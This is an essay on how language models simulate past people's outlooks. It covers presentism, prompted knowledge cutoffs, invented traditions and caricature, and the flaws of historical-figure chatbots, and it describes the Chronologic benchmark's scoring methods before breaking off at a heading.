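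Gangl seems right to distinguish choosing a subject because it matters now, which does not make the findings false, from applying a modern category against the evidence, which does. Sweet was therefore right to object to misuse, but wrong to require that historians always interpret the past from within the world of the people they study. Gangl also rejects the historian Kevin Gannon's opposite view that present concerns "absolutely" shape historical interpretation. If this were literally true, evidence could never overturn a historian's expectations.

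Armitage defends presentism more warmly but sets similar limits on it. He thinks historians should admit that present concerns motivate their choice of subject, and should use the past to show that present arrangements were never inevitable. He also sees no reason for a historian of bubonic plague to ignore modern knowledge of the disease. He considers translating old ideas into current terms unavoidable, but thinks it needs great care. He does not defend the teleology that Butterfield attacked, and he doubts that beliefs are uniform enough across time for historians to assume that people in the past thought as we do.

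Choosing questions by present interest is therefore the most innocent of the four habits, but it has a particular risk with a language model. A historian who takes a badly framed question to an archive often finds nothing, which is a useful warning that the question may be wrong, whereas a model will usually produce a fluent paragraph anyway. Researchers can reduce the risk by first asking the simulated person an open question, such as what troubles him about the quarrel, and by allowing "I do not understand you" as an answer.

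### Period style and period thought

Prompting a model to write in an old style does not remove present-day assumptions from its answers, and in 2024 it did not even produce the style. In the comparison described earlier, Underwood and colleagues had models continue passages from books first published between 1905 and 1914. People are poor at dating short passages, so the researchers trained RoBERTa, a smaller language model, on American texts from 1810 to 2009 to estimate publication dates. They compared its estimates for the real passages with its estimates for each model's continuations.

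They measured the gap with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If $P$ and $Q$ are two distributions of estimated dates and $M$ is their average, then

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{M(x)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x Q(x)\log\frac{Q(x)}{M(x)}$$

The score is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they overlap less. The vintage model GPT-1914 scored 0.006 against the real passages. GPT-4o scored 0.310 when the prompt gave one example, and the estimated dates of its passages peaked in the twenty-first century. With twenty examples it did no better, scoring 0.350. Fine-tuning worked far better on this test, bringing the smaller GPT-4o mini down to 0.002.

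That last number may overstate the success, because the dating program probably relied on coarse features of style and could easily miss a modern thought in old-fashioned prose. Underwood and colleagues therefore turned to human readers, using the 250 passages on subjects that people now understand differently. Three experts each judged 120 answers as plausible or not for a writer in 1914. They accepted 48 percent of answers from GPT-4o mini, 64 percent from GPT-4o and 80 percent from the fine-tuned GPT-4o mini.

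The experts agreed with each other 79.4 percent of the time, but they chose "plausible" about twice as often as "not plausible", so they would have agreed about 56 percent of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, was only 0.554, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The experts often had to look up facts, and they struggled to judge attitudes, such as how ethnocentric a writer had to be to seem plausible for 1914. Anyone judging a simulated moral outlook constantly faces this second problem, which can't be settled with a reference book.

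In a second, indirect test, new experts saw four unlabelled answers to the same question and tried to pick the one from a real book. Of 149 choices, 83 went to the real passage, 45 to the fine-tuned model, 15 to GPT-4o and 6 to GPT-4o mini. The experts chose the real passages nearly twice as often as the fine-tuned model's answers. If they had been unable to tell the two apart, they would have chosen each about equally often.

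These results are for 2024 models, and newer ones keep to a period's style far better. But the 2024 models' answers also revealed knowledge from after the period. Depending on the model, up to a fifth of the answers contained disclaimers such as "in 1914, it is not yet known that". A real writer in 1914 could not have known what would be discovered later. A more skilful model might leave out the disclaimer while later knowledge still shaped its answer.

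### Why a prompted cutoff fails

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, tested whether a prompt can make a model ignore later knowledge. They told models that their memory ended on the last day of a chosen year, then asked three kinds of question:

- **Facts that changed.** There were 675 of these, including whether women could compete in Olympic shooting events, with the cutoff set at 1956.
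- **Words that changed.** This set had 303 words. With a cutoff around 2010, for example, "TikTok" should mean the sound of a clock.
- **Answers that a later event changed indirectly.** In these 689 questions, the wording did not mention the event. With a cutoff of 2018, a model asked when Tokyo would hold the Olympics should say 2020, because only the pandemic moved them to 2021.

The researchers counted a prompt as successful when it changed the model's answer or, for word meanings, moved the answer closer to the older sense. Across DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o, the average success rate was about 82.5 percent for facts and 70.0 percent for words. The rate fell to 19.2 percent when the later event affected the answer only indirectly.

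The Olympics example shows why. When a question is directly about a later event, the model only has to recognise that the event came after the cutoff. To answer the Olympics question, it must first recognise that the remembered answer, 2021, depends on a pandemic that nobody has mentioned. It must then place the pandemic after the cutoff and work out what someone in 2018 would have expected. If it misses the first step, it won't recognise that the instruction to ignore later events applies.

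Reasoning models did much better on these indirect questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 70 to 72 percent of them and OpenAI's o3 on 48 to 53 percent, depending on the prompt, while GPT-4o succeeded on 14 to 20 percent. This supports the view that the task needs causal reasoning as well as memory. Gao and colleagues also suggest that missing dates in the training text may contribute to the failures.

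But telling a model to reason can make it less accurate. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o on a filtered set of the indirect questions. With an ordinary cutoff prompt, it chose the right answer 50.5 percent of the time. Adding "Let's think step by step" cut this to 25.1 percent, perhaps because the reasoning brought up later facts. Accuracy rose to 66.4 percent when the model first restated its cutoff and then recalled relevant facts with their dates. Because of the filtering, these figures aren't comparable with those from the earlier study, but even with the best prompt, GPT-4o got about a third of the questions wrong.

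Asai and colleagues also tested Llama 3.3 70B on 900 historical events whose dates it had given correctly. They asked it whether each event had ever occurred, setting the cutoff in the year of the event or up to nine years earlier. With the ordinary prompt, the model still failed 28 percent of the time, and ignorance of the dates cannot explain these failures.

Neither study asked moral questions, but many moral questions resemble the one about the Olympics. Suppose a user asks a persona of 1925 whether the state should sterilise people it considers unfit. In 1927 the United States Supreme Court upheld Virginia's sterilisation law by eight votes to one. Much of today's horror at the idea comes from what the Nazis did, though the question does not mention them. A model told to ignore everything after 1925 might stop mentioning the Nazis but still condemn sterilisation in the way people do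 today.

This could be even harder to correct than the Olympics answer. A model can compare 2021 with 2018, but horror at sterilisation has no date to compare. Some people in 1925, notably Catholics, did oppose sterilisation, so a later attitude might be mistaken for theirs. A researcher could look for the difference in the reasons the persona gives, since a Catholic of 1925 would probably have appealed to natural law and the limits of state power over the body. If the persona says only that the idea is obviously monstrous, the model may have kept a later judgement while leaving out the history that produced it.

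### Gadamer's defence of the interpreter

The German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer argued in *Truth and Method* (1960) that nobody can understand a text by leaving their own time behind. Readers always bring expectations about what the words mean and what would be sensible to say. Gadamer called these expectations prejudices, without meaning that they were necessarily bad, and thought that a reader who had none could not begin to understand a text. When a text contradicts an expectation, the reader notices having held it, revises it and reads on. The reader's horizon, which is everything they can see from where they stand, expands to include the text's meaning. Gadamer called this process the fusion of horizons.

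Underwood and colleagues suggest that some anachronism may be unavoidable. Even Butterfield admits that a historian can never entirely escape his own age. If they are right, it makes no sense to criticise a simulation merely because a present-day person has to interpret it.

Gadamer's argument fully excuses choosing questions by present interest, because an interpreter has to begin from some concern. It also allows interpreters to use later concepts when they explain the past to themselves, provided they let the text correct them. He even gives hindsight a role, because a work's later influence is part of what readers bring to it. Nobody today can read Luther as if the Reformation had never happened. He gives much less support to judging the past by present standards, because he wanted readers to treat an old text's claims as possibly true, and so to be prepared to find that they themselves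 are wrong.

But all of this applies to the interpreter, who in a conversation with a simulated officer is the user. The user already brings a present-day outlook. If the model's answer reflects that outlook too, there is no second horizon to fuse with the user's, and nothing in the answer can upset the user's expectations. Gadamer's theory therefore gives a further reason to keep later attitudes out of the officer's reply.

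The literary theorist E. D. Hirsch objected in *Validity in Interpretation* (1967) that readers must grasp a text's perspective before they can fuse it with their own. Gadamer's defenders can reply that readers do both at once, by returning to the text and correcting themselves. That reply is weaker for a simulation, because the model generates its text on request. A printed sermon of 1830 stays the same however often a reader objects to it, but a user who dislikes the officer's answer can rephrase the question until the model portrays a more agreeable officer.

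The model still can't avoid some mixing of past and present in its reply. No officer of 1830 had heard a question about "performing masculinity", so the model must either leave him baffled or turn the question into one he could follow, perhaps whether men fight for fear of seeming unmanly. This justifies some translation of later words and concepts, but not having the officer know that duelling would soon disappear or feel ashamed of it.

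## Invented tradition, pastiche and caricature

The officer's reply could contain no later knowledge and still mislead if the model's idea of an officer came from Regency romances and costume dramas. Much of what people now associate with a past era took shape long after it. Hobsbawm and Ranger's *The Invention of Tradition* (1983) gave this process its usual name. Its essays help explain how a model's fluent imitation of a Victorian could reflect later generations more than the Victorians themselves.

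### Traditions younger than they look

The historian Eric Hobsbawm defined an invented tradition as a set of practices, usually ritual or symbolic, meant to instil values and norms of behaviour through repetition. Repeating a practice implies that people have always done it, but the link with the past is largely artificial. Some invented traditions have a known starting point, such as the British monarch's Christmas broadcast, which began in 1932. Others, such as the rituals of football's Cup Final, developed within a few years and are harder to trace.

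Hobsbawm contrasted tradition, which is supposed to stay fixed, with custom, which can change as long as each change seems compatible with precedent. Villagers who claimed common land "from time immemorial", for example, were often asserting what they had recently won from the lord. In Hobsbawm's illustration, custom is what judges do, and tradition is the wig and robe they wear to do it. A model can describe a simulated judge's wig in one sentence, but the judge's moral outlook lies in how he decides cases, which is much harder to imitate.

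The best-known case in *The Invention of Tradition* is Hugh Trevor-Roper's account of Scottish Highland dress. Yee (1995), reviewing the book, was "astounded" to learn from it that an Englishman had invented the kilt. According to Trevor-Roper, Highlanders wore a long plaid belted at the waist until about 1730, when Thomas Rawlinson, a Lancashire Quaker who ran an iron furnace in the Highlands, found it too cumbersome for his workers. Rawlinson had a tailor separate the lower half and sew in the pleats. Parliament banned Highland dress after the Jacobite rising of 1745 but exempted the Highland regiments, which kept the kilt in use.

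Clan tartans came later still. When George IV visited Edinburgh in 1822, the novelist Walter Scott organised the pageantry and urged the clan chiefs to attend in tartan. Manufacturers were happy to supply it. One pattern began as "No. 155", became "Kidd" when a Mr Kidd bought it in bulk to clothe slaves in the West Indies, and ended up as "Macpherson". In 1842 two brothers who claimed royal Stuart descent published a forgery that they presented as an old manuscript describing each clan's tartan.

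Terence Ranger's chapter on colonial Africa is closer to what a language model does, because many of the people who invented traditions there thought they were recording existing ones. British officials wanted to govern through African institutions, and assumed that every African belonged to a tribe with a chief and a fixed body of customary law. Ranger argued that most Africans in the nineteenth century had moved between several identities, as a chief's subject at one moment and a member of a cult, clan or guild at another. Officials asked chiefs and elders what the custom was, wrote down the answers and had courts enforce them. The people they asked had their own interests. Elders appealed to tradition to control the young, and men to control women. Rules that people had once argued over and adjusted became rigid when officials wrote them down.

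### What the critics objected to

Trevor-Roper's critics think he overstated his case. Some historians of dress believe that Highlanders wore the lower half of the plaid on its own before Rawlinson arrived. Tartan itself is certainly older. Martin Martin, a Gaelic-speaking traveller from Skye, reported in 1703 that an experienced observer could guess where a man lived from the pattern of his plaid. Trevor-Roper's best-supported claim is that the fixed link between a pattern and a surname was new.

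In a 1993 essay, Ranger criticised his own chapter. He thought the word "invention" implied a single deliberate act, usually by a European, and gave Africans too small a role. He now preferred "imagined", a term borrowed from Benedict Anderson's work on nations, because many people had imagined these traditions over a long time and had fought about what they meant. The historian Thomas Spear added in 2003 that colonial officials could not make up whatever they liked. They had little use for a chief whom nobody regarded as legitimate, so they had to build on what people already accepted.

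A broader objection is that people invented every tradition at some point. The anthropologists Richard Handler and Jocelyn Linnekin argued in 1984 that people always interpret tradition in the present, so a tradition's age can't show whether it is genuine. Hobsbawm himself thought that people had probably invented traditions in every time and place historians study. The objection is a good reason not to look down on Scots who marry in kilts. But it doesn't change when each tradition began, and a simulation has to get those dates right. A simulated Highlander of 1700 who speaks of his ancient clan tartan is an anachronism, whereas an Edinburgh lady of 1850 should believe in it, because many people did by then.

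### A later generation's Victorians

Moral outlooks can acquire false histories in the same way. The popular story that the Victorians covered their piano legs for decency was first told about Americans. In 1839 the English novelist Captain Frederick Marryat described a piano in frilled trousers at a girls' school in the United States, which amused English readers as an example of American prudery. Later writers told the story about the Victorians themselves, as Matthew Sweet recounts in *Inventing the Victorians* (2001).

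A model can pick up such an image only if its training text contains plenty of it. Present-day models probably meet this condition, because they learn from later novels, film scripts, textbooks and websites as well as from what people wrote at the time, though developers rarely publish the proportions.

It is less certain that a model confuses writing from a period with later writing about it. A model predicts text better if it can recognise when the text was written, so it probably learns that a sermon of 1850 and a romance of 2010 are written differently. The problem is the prompt. Few people in 1850 introduced themselves as Victorians, so a request to "answer as a Victorian" looks much more like something written today, and the model's answer will tend to resemble later writing about the period. If this is right, a model could know a good deal about how people wrote in 1850 and still bring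 up covered piano legs when asked to answer as a Victorian.

The analogy with invented tradition fails because a language model has no political aim. Scott wanted to reconcile Highlanders, Lowlanders and the Crown, and colonial officials wanted subjects they could govern. It makes no sense to ask whose interests a model's Victorian serves, although one can ask that about the later writers it learned from and the company that trained it. Ranger's worry that "invention" implies a single deliberate inventor applies even more strongly here. Scots also made the kilt a real tradition by adopting it, whereas a model that repeats the story of Victorians putting trousers on piano legs cannot make it true of 1850.

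A researcher who suspects an inherited image can look for the earliest source of the detail, which is how the piano story was discredited. The researcher can also change the stated date. Popular images of the Victorians rarely distinguish 1840 from 1890, so if a persona's views on marriage stay the same across those fifty years, the model is probably not reconstructing either date. Questions about disputes mostly absent from later fiction are also useful. From 1835 until 1907, for example, English law did not allow a widower to marry his late wife's sister, and Parliament repeatedly debated the ban. A persona that can argue either side, from Leviticus or from the needs of motherless children, is drawing on more than costume drama. The researcher can also compare the persona's answers with those of a vintage model, which could have absorbed a later image only through leakage.

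None of these checks is conclusive, because a later image can be correct. Novelists do research too, and some Victorians really were prudish.

Pastiche is the same problem in matters of style, because it imitates the recognisable features of a period's writing without its range of thought. The Victorians called the fake-antique prose of their historical novelists "Wardour Street English", after a London street known for imitation antique furniture. A model that had learned only a period's style could produce similar prose. In *Chronologic*, Underwood and colleagues require an answer to be accurate and fit the stated social perspective, as well as match the period's style.

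### Speaking as a group, or about it

Researchers can use living people to test whether a model asked to speak as a member of a group draws on what others have written about that group. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, recruited 3,200 people in the United States across 16 identities defined by race, gender, age or disability. Some answered questions as themselves, while others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. The researchers then prompted four models, including GPT-4, to answer as a member of each group, and collected 100 answers for every combination of group and source. They used six measures to test whether the models' answers were closer to members' answers or to outsiders'.

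Each identity had 24 comparisons, one for each combination of six measures and four models. When the models were asked what it is like to be such a person in American society, their answers for a White person were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 23 of the 24 comparisons, compared with 18 for a person with impaired vision and 16 for a non-binary person. Results on political questions were more mixed, with the same pattern in 32 of 48 comparisons for non-binary people but only 15 of 48 for White people. The effect disappeared in tasks such as judging whether a message was toxic, where identity made little difference to anyone's answers. GPT-4's reply to a question about immigration illustrates the resemblance to outsiders' imitations. Answering as a person with impaired vision, it explained that it could not fully see the crowds at the border.

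The proposed explanation is that people seldom state their identity when they write, whereas outsiders name a group to discuss it. The Victorians are an extreme case, because every writer of the last hundred years has been an outsider to them. But the study covered living Americans and models from the summer of 2023, so it supports this mechanism but does not show how strongly the mechanism affects simulations of the past.

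Wang and colleagues also found flattening, meaning that a model's answers varied less than those of the group's real members. This held for nearly every group, model and measure. A hundred answers from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 typically covered only three of the five positions on a scale.

They blame the way models learn, arguing that training rewards the more likely answer. That explanation seems incomplete. Suppose a share $p$ of writers take one side of a question and the model gives that side a probability $q$. The average penalty in pretraining is

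$$L(q) = -p\log q - (1-p)\log(1-q)$$

which is smallest when $q = p$. If 70 percent of writers approve of something, pretraining rewards the model for giving approval a probability of 70 percent, not 100. Post-training is the likelier cause of much of the flattening, and Wang and colleagues suspect it in the GPT models themselves. If so, a base model would be the better choice for anyone who wants to recover the disagreements of 1850.

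Two simple remedies helped a little. One was to prompt with a name, such as Darnell Pierre, instead of the label "Black man". This often brought answers closer to what Black participants had said, though it helped less for White identities. A historian could similarly try a named weaver from Rochdale instead of "a Victorian", but the result may not carry over. The other remedy was to raise the temperature, which makes a model choose unlikely words more often, but GPT-4 became incoherent before its answers were as varied in meaning as people's.

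### Measuring caricature

An answer can also go wrong by exaggerating what sets a group apart. In *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) call an answer a caricature if it both individuates the persona, so that a reader could tell it from anyone else's answer, and exaggerates the persona's typical traits at the expense of the topic. Individuation alone is harmless, since groups do differ on some topics.

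Imagine that a model has to comment on railway timetables as a Victorian clergyman. The method compares three sets of a hundred answers each:

- the clergyman on railway timetables
- an unspecified "person" on railway timetables
- the clergyman with no subject given

The researchers convert each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that points in a similar direction to the embeddings of texts with similar meanings. To test individuation, they train a simple classifier to distinguish the clergyman's timetable answers from the person's, then try it on answers left out of its training. Accuracy near 50 percent means the two are indistinguishable, so there can be no caricature and the test stops.

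To test exaggeration, they find the words that most distinguish the clergyman with no subject from the person discussing timetables. Say these are "Providence" and "flock" on one side and "delay" and "platform" on the other. The difference between the average embeddings of the two groups of words gives an axis $V$, which runs from the subject to the persona. Writing $c$ for a set's average similarity to that axis, the score is

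$$E = \frac{c_{\text{clergyman, timetables}} - c_{\text{person, timetables}}}{c_{\text{clergyman, no subject}} - c_{\text{person, timetables}}}$$

If the three similarities are 0.20, −0.10 and 0.30, in the order of the list above, the score is 0.30 divided by 0.40, or 0.75. This places the simulated clergyman's answer three-quarters of the way from a generic discussion of trains to a generic portrayal of a clergyman.

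Cheng and colleagues applied this method to GPT-4 with 15 present-day personas, in imitation forum posts and interviews. The classifier could pick out every persona. In the forum posts, exaggeration was highest for non-binary, Black, Hispanic, Middle-Eastern and conservative personas. In the interviews, an 80-year-old persona also scored high. Broad, uncontroversial subjects such as health produced much more caricature than specific ones. This suggests that a history student would get more caricature by asking "what do you think about marriage?" than by asking "may a widower marry his late wife's sister?"

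The score can miss stereotypes. GPT-4's simulated women wrote contentedly about vacuum cleaners yet scored low, because the score counts a stereotype only if it displaces the subject. The method also compares a model's output only with its other output, not with real people's writing, so it cannot distinguish an exaggeration from an accurate portrayal of people who did bring everything back to one theme. This is a serious problem for simulating the past, because many real clergymen saw Providence in a railway accident, and a model that reproduced them accurately might get a high score. To check for exaggeration, a researcher would have to run the same calculation on real sermons and see whether the model's clergyman scores higher.

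### Chatbots that voice historical figures

In January 2023 an app called Historical Figures offered simulated conversations with more than 20,000 people from the past, including leading Nazis. NDTV reported that one user posted a chat in which Heinrich Himmler, who ran the SS and organised the Holocaust, apologised for his part in it. The real Himmler is on record telling SS officers at Posen in October 1943 that they were exterminating the Jews, and praising them for having remained decent while doing it. His outlook was horrifying partly because he felt duty and self-pity where we would expect guilt, and the bot replaced these with the remorse a person today would want him to feel.

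Not every answer was contrite. The Jerusalem Post reported that when NBC News tested the app, its simulated Hitler called the murder of the Jews "a terrible mistake" but also "necessary", claiming that they had threatened Germany. The answer combines modern regret with a period justification, and so represents nobody's actual outlook.

Henry Ford is a harder case because his public position changed. Zane Cooper, who tried the Ford bot, told The Forward that it was not honest about Ford's deep antisemitism (*Artificial intelligence chat app lets you talk to virtual high-ranking Nazis*). Ford's newspaper had published attacks on Jews for years, but he apologised publicly in 1927 under pressure from a lawsuit. A bot that voiced Ford in late 1927 might therefore apologise, though historians would still argue about whether he meant it, while one that voiced him in 1921 should not.

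The developer, Sidhant Chadda, replied that the app was a work in progress and that he left out any response he detected as racist, sexist or hateful. According to ForkLog, he also told reporters that it "won't be perfect", and each chat opened with a warning about inaccuracies. The warning is reasonable, but the filter makes the problem worse. If a program deletes Himmler's hateful answers, the remaining ones will be evasive or apologetic.

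Two years later, the historian Henrik Schönemann tried an Anne Frank bot made by SchoolAI, a company that sells chatbots to schools. Futurism reported that the bot seemed to avoid blaming the Nazis for Frank's death and steered the conversation towards something positive. In *Strengthening ethical AI in classrooms* (2025), SchoolAI said it had found nothing in the bot's instructions that would directly minimise the Holocaust. The instructions were to keep answers short, stay in character and stick to the theme of the lesson, so when asked who killed her, the bot had answered "I died of illness in a concentration camp". SchoolAI changed the bot so that it names Bergen-Belsen and adds a separate note about the Nazi regime. The company kept its historical-figure bots, saying that teachers supervise the chats and find that they engage students.

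The separate note is an improvement, because students can see that it is not Anne Frank speaking. But the corrected bot still gives them a later generation's version of her, since the new answer has her say that she believed in people's goodness "despite the tragedy". She wrote that people are good at heart in July 1944, about three weeks before her arrest, and nobody knows what she believed in Bergen-Belsen. The 1955 Broadway play ended with that line, and the novelist Cynthia Ozick, among others, objected that this turned a murdered girl into a source of comfort.

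Museums face the same choice between accuracy and liveliness. *If These Walls Could Talk* (2026) proposes that museums openly present such bots as fictional characters. This would stop visitors from mistaking the answers for testimony, but it means giving up on using the answers as evidence.

### How strong the assistant's pull is

In Res Obscura, Benjamin Breen explains these bots by saying that a model told to act like Lincoln is still "a 2026 chatbot" underneath. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 partly support this, but they concern fictional characters and factual beliefs, not the moral views of past people.

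In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had leading models play 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. Another model scored each performance, starting from 5 and deducting points for each lapse from the character's traits. The average score was 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. The largest drop was between flawed but good characters and egoists. Models often replaced subtle manipulation with plain aggression.

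This makes it plausible that models soften past views, but most people of the past were unlike fictional villains. A planter of 1850 who defended slavery usually thought himself a good Christian and a kind master. Playing him as a brute would satisfy a reader who wanted a villain, but it would be a caricature, and the hard part for a model is to portray him as sincere.

*ANIMASK* (2026) separates a character's voice from its choices. Six models replayed forty stories, and at each decision the researchers distinguished the persona's effect from what the model would have done anyway. The personas stayed recognisable, but the plots drifted from the originals because the models' defaults limited what the characters did. A simulated duellist might likewise keep his manners but avoid fighting the duel.

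A model playing a period persona may also abandon the persona's beliefs when a user pushes back. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, gave models 15 historical personas and tested claims that people of the time accepted but that are now known to be false, such as the claim that an invisible ether carries light. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 300 in-character answers for each persona, which made it very convincing on the surface. When they challenged a claim with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", the model maintained it only 14.2 percent of the time. A deeper kind of character training raised this to 62.3 percent.

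Sturgeon and colleagues also used a probe, a simple classifier trained to distinguish true statements from false ones using a model's internal activity. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the score of the period's beliefs by only 0.05, on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. They acknowledge that the probe may be detecting something other than belief, and the results might differ for moral claims. Still, if a student keeps asking a simulated Victorian whether he is sure, the model may soon drop the role and answer as the assistant.

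Models trained only on old text are not built on a modern assistant. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes two Polish models trained on writing from before 1918. Given the phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", the smaller model continued with a stock figure of the period's antisemitic press, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The larger one adopted the tone of a population study, with invented and contradictory statistics. The prompt had raised the subject, and when the larger model was given a neutral newspaper opening instead, it wrote a birth notice. These are single samples, but nothing in them has been softened for a modern reader. Still, the tavern-keeper is a caricature drawn by hostile writers of the time, and reproducing it faithfully reveals very little about what Jewish tavern-keepers themselves thought right or wrong.

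## Testing whether an answer fits its period

A historian can judge a handful of samples, like those from the two Polish models, by reading each one. Comparing many models on many subjects requires a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a method for scoring any model's answers. In September 2026, Underwood and colleagues released Chronologic, a benchmark for the years 1831 to 1930. Its 866 questions come from 187 texts, including diaries, trial records, textbooks and novels.

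Some of these texts may be in the models' training data, so a model could give a good answer from memory. The researchers avoided famous authors and checked for memorisation by blanking out obscure proper names in 60 passages and asking four models to fill them in. All 240 attempts failed. Memory probably explains little of what follows, although the four models did not include the newest ones.

### Questions with a speaker attached

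The questions fall into three broad groups. In 359, the model fills a gap in a passage, such as a missing clause or the opening sentence of a paragraph. In another 273, it writes something new, either a short passage or a line of dialogue for a character in a novel. The remaining 234 test knowledge and inference. In 62 of these, the right response is "insufficient information", because nobody at the time could have known the answer. For example, in one question the model must give the main advantage of the ferrite rod antenna from the perspective of a 1924 radio manual, about two decades before such antennas existed.

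Every question comes with a frame, a short description of who is answering and when. For a plain fact this may be only "an American encyclopedia published in 1897". A contested subject needs more detail, because a model asked for "the Victorian view" tends to produce stilted remarks about propriety. In the question about Macaulay and Indian education, described earlier, the frame names Basu's history and introduces him as a physician, nationalist and historian. The genuine answer is his passage crediting Indians and their Hindu College. One wrong answer is the government commission's statement that Macaulay's advocacy "turned the scale against the Orientalists", the officials who favoured teaching in Eastern languages. A model can't reject it by checking facts, because there is evidence for both accounts. According to Banglapedia's *Hindu College*, the committee behind the college raised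 113,179 rupees nearly twenty years before Macaulay's minute of 1835, and its principal donors, the Maharajah of Burdwan and Gopee Mohun Thakur, gave 10,000 each. But the government did redirect its education spending towards English after Macaulay wrote his minute. To answer well, the model has to know which of these facts Basu would have stressed.

Chronologic asks some questions under more than one frame. In one case, a model must say what happens to the soul after death as a theosophical magazine of 1903 would have. The magazine held that the personality retreats into a germ from which another body will grow. Answers from other religious traditions count as wrong there, though some are correct under other frames. These questions are the part of Chronologic closest to a test of moral outlook, because the model has to give different answers for speakers with different convictions.

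### Scoring the probability of a genuine answer

For models whose parameters are public, Underwood and colleagues compare the likelihood per token of the genuine answer with that of the distractors. They summarise the result with a Brier score, the average squared gap between a model's probabilities and the truth. For one question with $N$ candidate answers,

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

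where $p_i$ is the probability the model gives to answer $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 for the genuine answer and 0 for a distractor. Suppose a model gives Basu's passage 0.4, the commission's 0.3, and two other distractors 0.2 and 0.1. The squared gaps are 0.36, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, so the score is 0.125. A perfect score is 0, and a model that was certain of the commission's answer would score 0.5. The measure therefore penalises misplaced confidence as well as wrong choices.

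The base version of Talkie, the vintage model that Levine and colleagues trained on text from before 1931, came first with 0.1574. The weakest model, Qwen 2.5 7B, scored 0.1628. The differences are small, and Talkie did only slightly better than a model that divided its probability equally among five answers, which would score 0.16 by the formula above.

The differences are clearer in how often each model gave the genuine answer the highest probability. On the gap-filling questions, base Talkie did so 39.5 percent of the time, compared with 18.2 percent for a Talkie of the same size trained on web text. Qwen 2.5 72B, a much larger modern model, did so only 10.8 percent of the time, which is worse than random guessing. The genuine answers are long enough for their style to determine their probability, so a modern model gives the modern-sounding distractor a higher probability regardless of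 its content. On knowledge questions, where many answers are only a few words long, the scores were much closer, with base Talkie at 44.0 percent, the web-trained Talkie at 34.1 percent and Qwen at 38.0 percent.

### Grading what a model writes

Commercial models rarely allow this kind of measurement, so researchers have to grade what the models write. For 520 of the simpler questions, a judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, compares the new answer with the genuine one, both unlabeled, and decides which is more accurate for its context and more relevant. The new answer passes if it wins or ties. On pairs whose correct result the researchers already knew, the judge accepted a wrong answer 2.7 percent of the time and rejected a good one 4.2 percent of the time.

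Pass or fail is too crude for the question about Macaulay. An answer might make Basu's main point but give Macaulay more credit than Basu would have done. The other 346 questions, including all the writing tasks, therefore allow partial credit. Underwood and colleagues had found in their 2025 study that people could pick out a genuine passage beside an imitation but struggled to rate a passage on its own, so the new method also relies on comparisons:

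1. The judge, here Claude Sonnet 5, compares every pair of reference answers, genuine and false, and chooses the one that better fits the frame. It sees each pair in both orders and has a list of reasons for rejecting answers to that question.
2. A statistical model turns these results into a strength for each reference answer.
3. The judge compares the new answer with every reference answer, which gives the new answer a strength on the same scale.
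4. A second formula converts that strength into a score between 0 and 1.

The statistical model in step 2 is the Bradley–Terry model, which works much like chess ratings. If answers $i$ and $j$ have strengths $\theta_i$ and $\theta_j$, the probability that $i$ wins is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}}$$

Two answers of equal strength each have a 50 percent chance of winning a comparison. If one answer leads by 1, its chance is 73 percent, and if it leads by 3, its chance is 95 percent. The researchers know which answer won each comparison, so they estimate the strengths that best explain those results.

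The paper gives the strengths for a question about coastal guns, framed as one for a US Army engineer writing in 1861: will rifled guns replace the new large smooth-bore ones? Two genuine passages from the engineer's book have strengths of 4.33 and 1.40. An imitation by Claude Opus 5 has a strength of 1.34, and one by Gemini 3.6 Flash has −1.61. Two real texts from other contexts, dated 1873 and 1864, have −2.33 and −3.12. GPT-4o's answer beat the two texts from other contexts but lost to both imitations, which put it at −1.65. By the formula, it has about a 66 percent chance of beating the 1873 text, 49 percent for Gemini's imitation and 5 percent for Claude's.

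GPT-4o wrote that both kinds of gun would coexist "until rifled technology matures further". It probably lost comparisons because of that phrase. The judge's instructions for this question rule out answers that are too confident that rifled guns would prevail, which was still uncertain in 1861. GPT-4o's answer contains no fact from after 1861, so a simple check for later facts would have missed the hindsight.

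To convert a strength into a score, the researchers subtract the average strength of the genuine answers. Here that average is 2.87, so GPT-4o's difference, $\Delta$, is −4.52. The score is then

$$p_{\text{fit}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+b\Delta)}}$$

The slope $b$ is estimated mainly from the 80 questions that have more than one genuine answer. One genuine answer is held out and scored as if a model had written it. Its distance from the other genuine answers shows how much real writers in the same position differed. The value of $a$ is set so that an average genuine answer scores 0.90, which makes $a$ about 2.20. GPT-4o's published score of 0.159 implies a slope of about 0.86.

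The researchers set the score of an average genuine answer at 0.90 to make these scores comparable with those for the simpler questions. Without this adjustment, such an answer would have scored somewhere between 0.33 and 0.65. A result of 70 on the writing tasks should therefore be compared with 90 for genuine prose, and doesn't mean that 70 percent of the answers were right.

Differences between models are easier to interpret, because Underwood and colleagues checked them against human preferences. Six readers compared 90 pairs of answers, with two readers for each pair. The readers agreed with each other in 66.7 percent of cases, and the automatic ranking agreed with them in 68.9 percent. Both figures are low partly because the researchers deliberately included many close pairs. They estimate that a ten-point lead on the writing tasks raises the chance that a reader prefers the leading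 model's answer from 50 to 55 percent. They also estimate that leads of 11 points or more are statistically significant.

### Two judges of style

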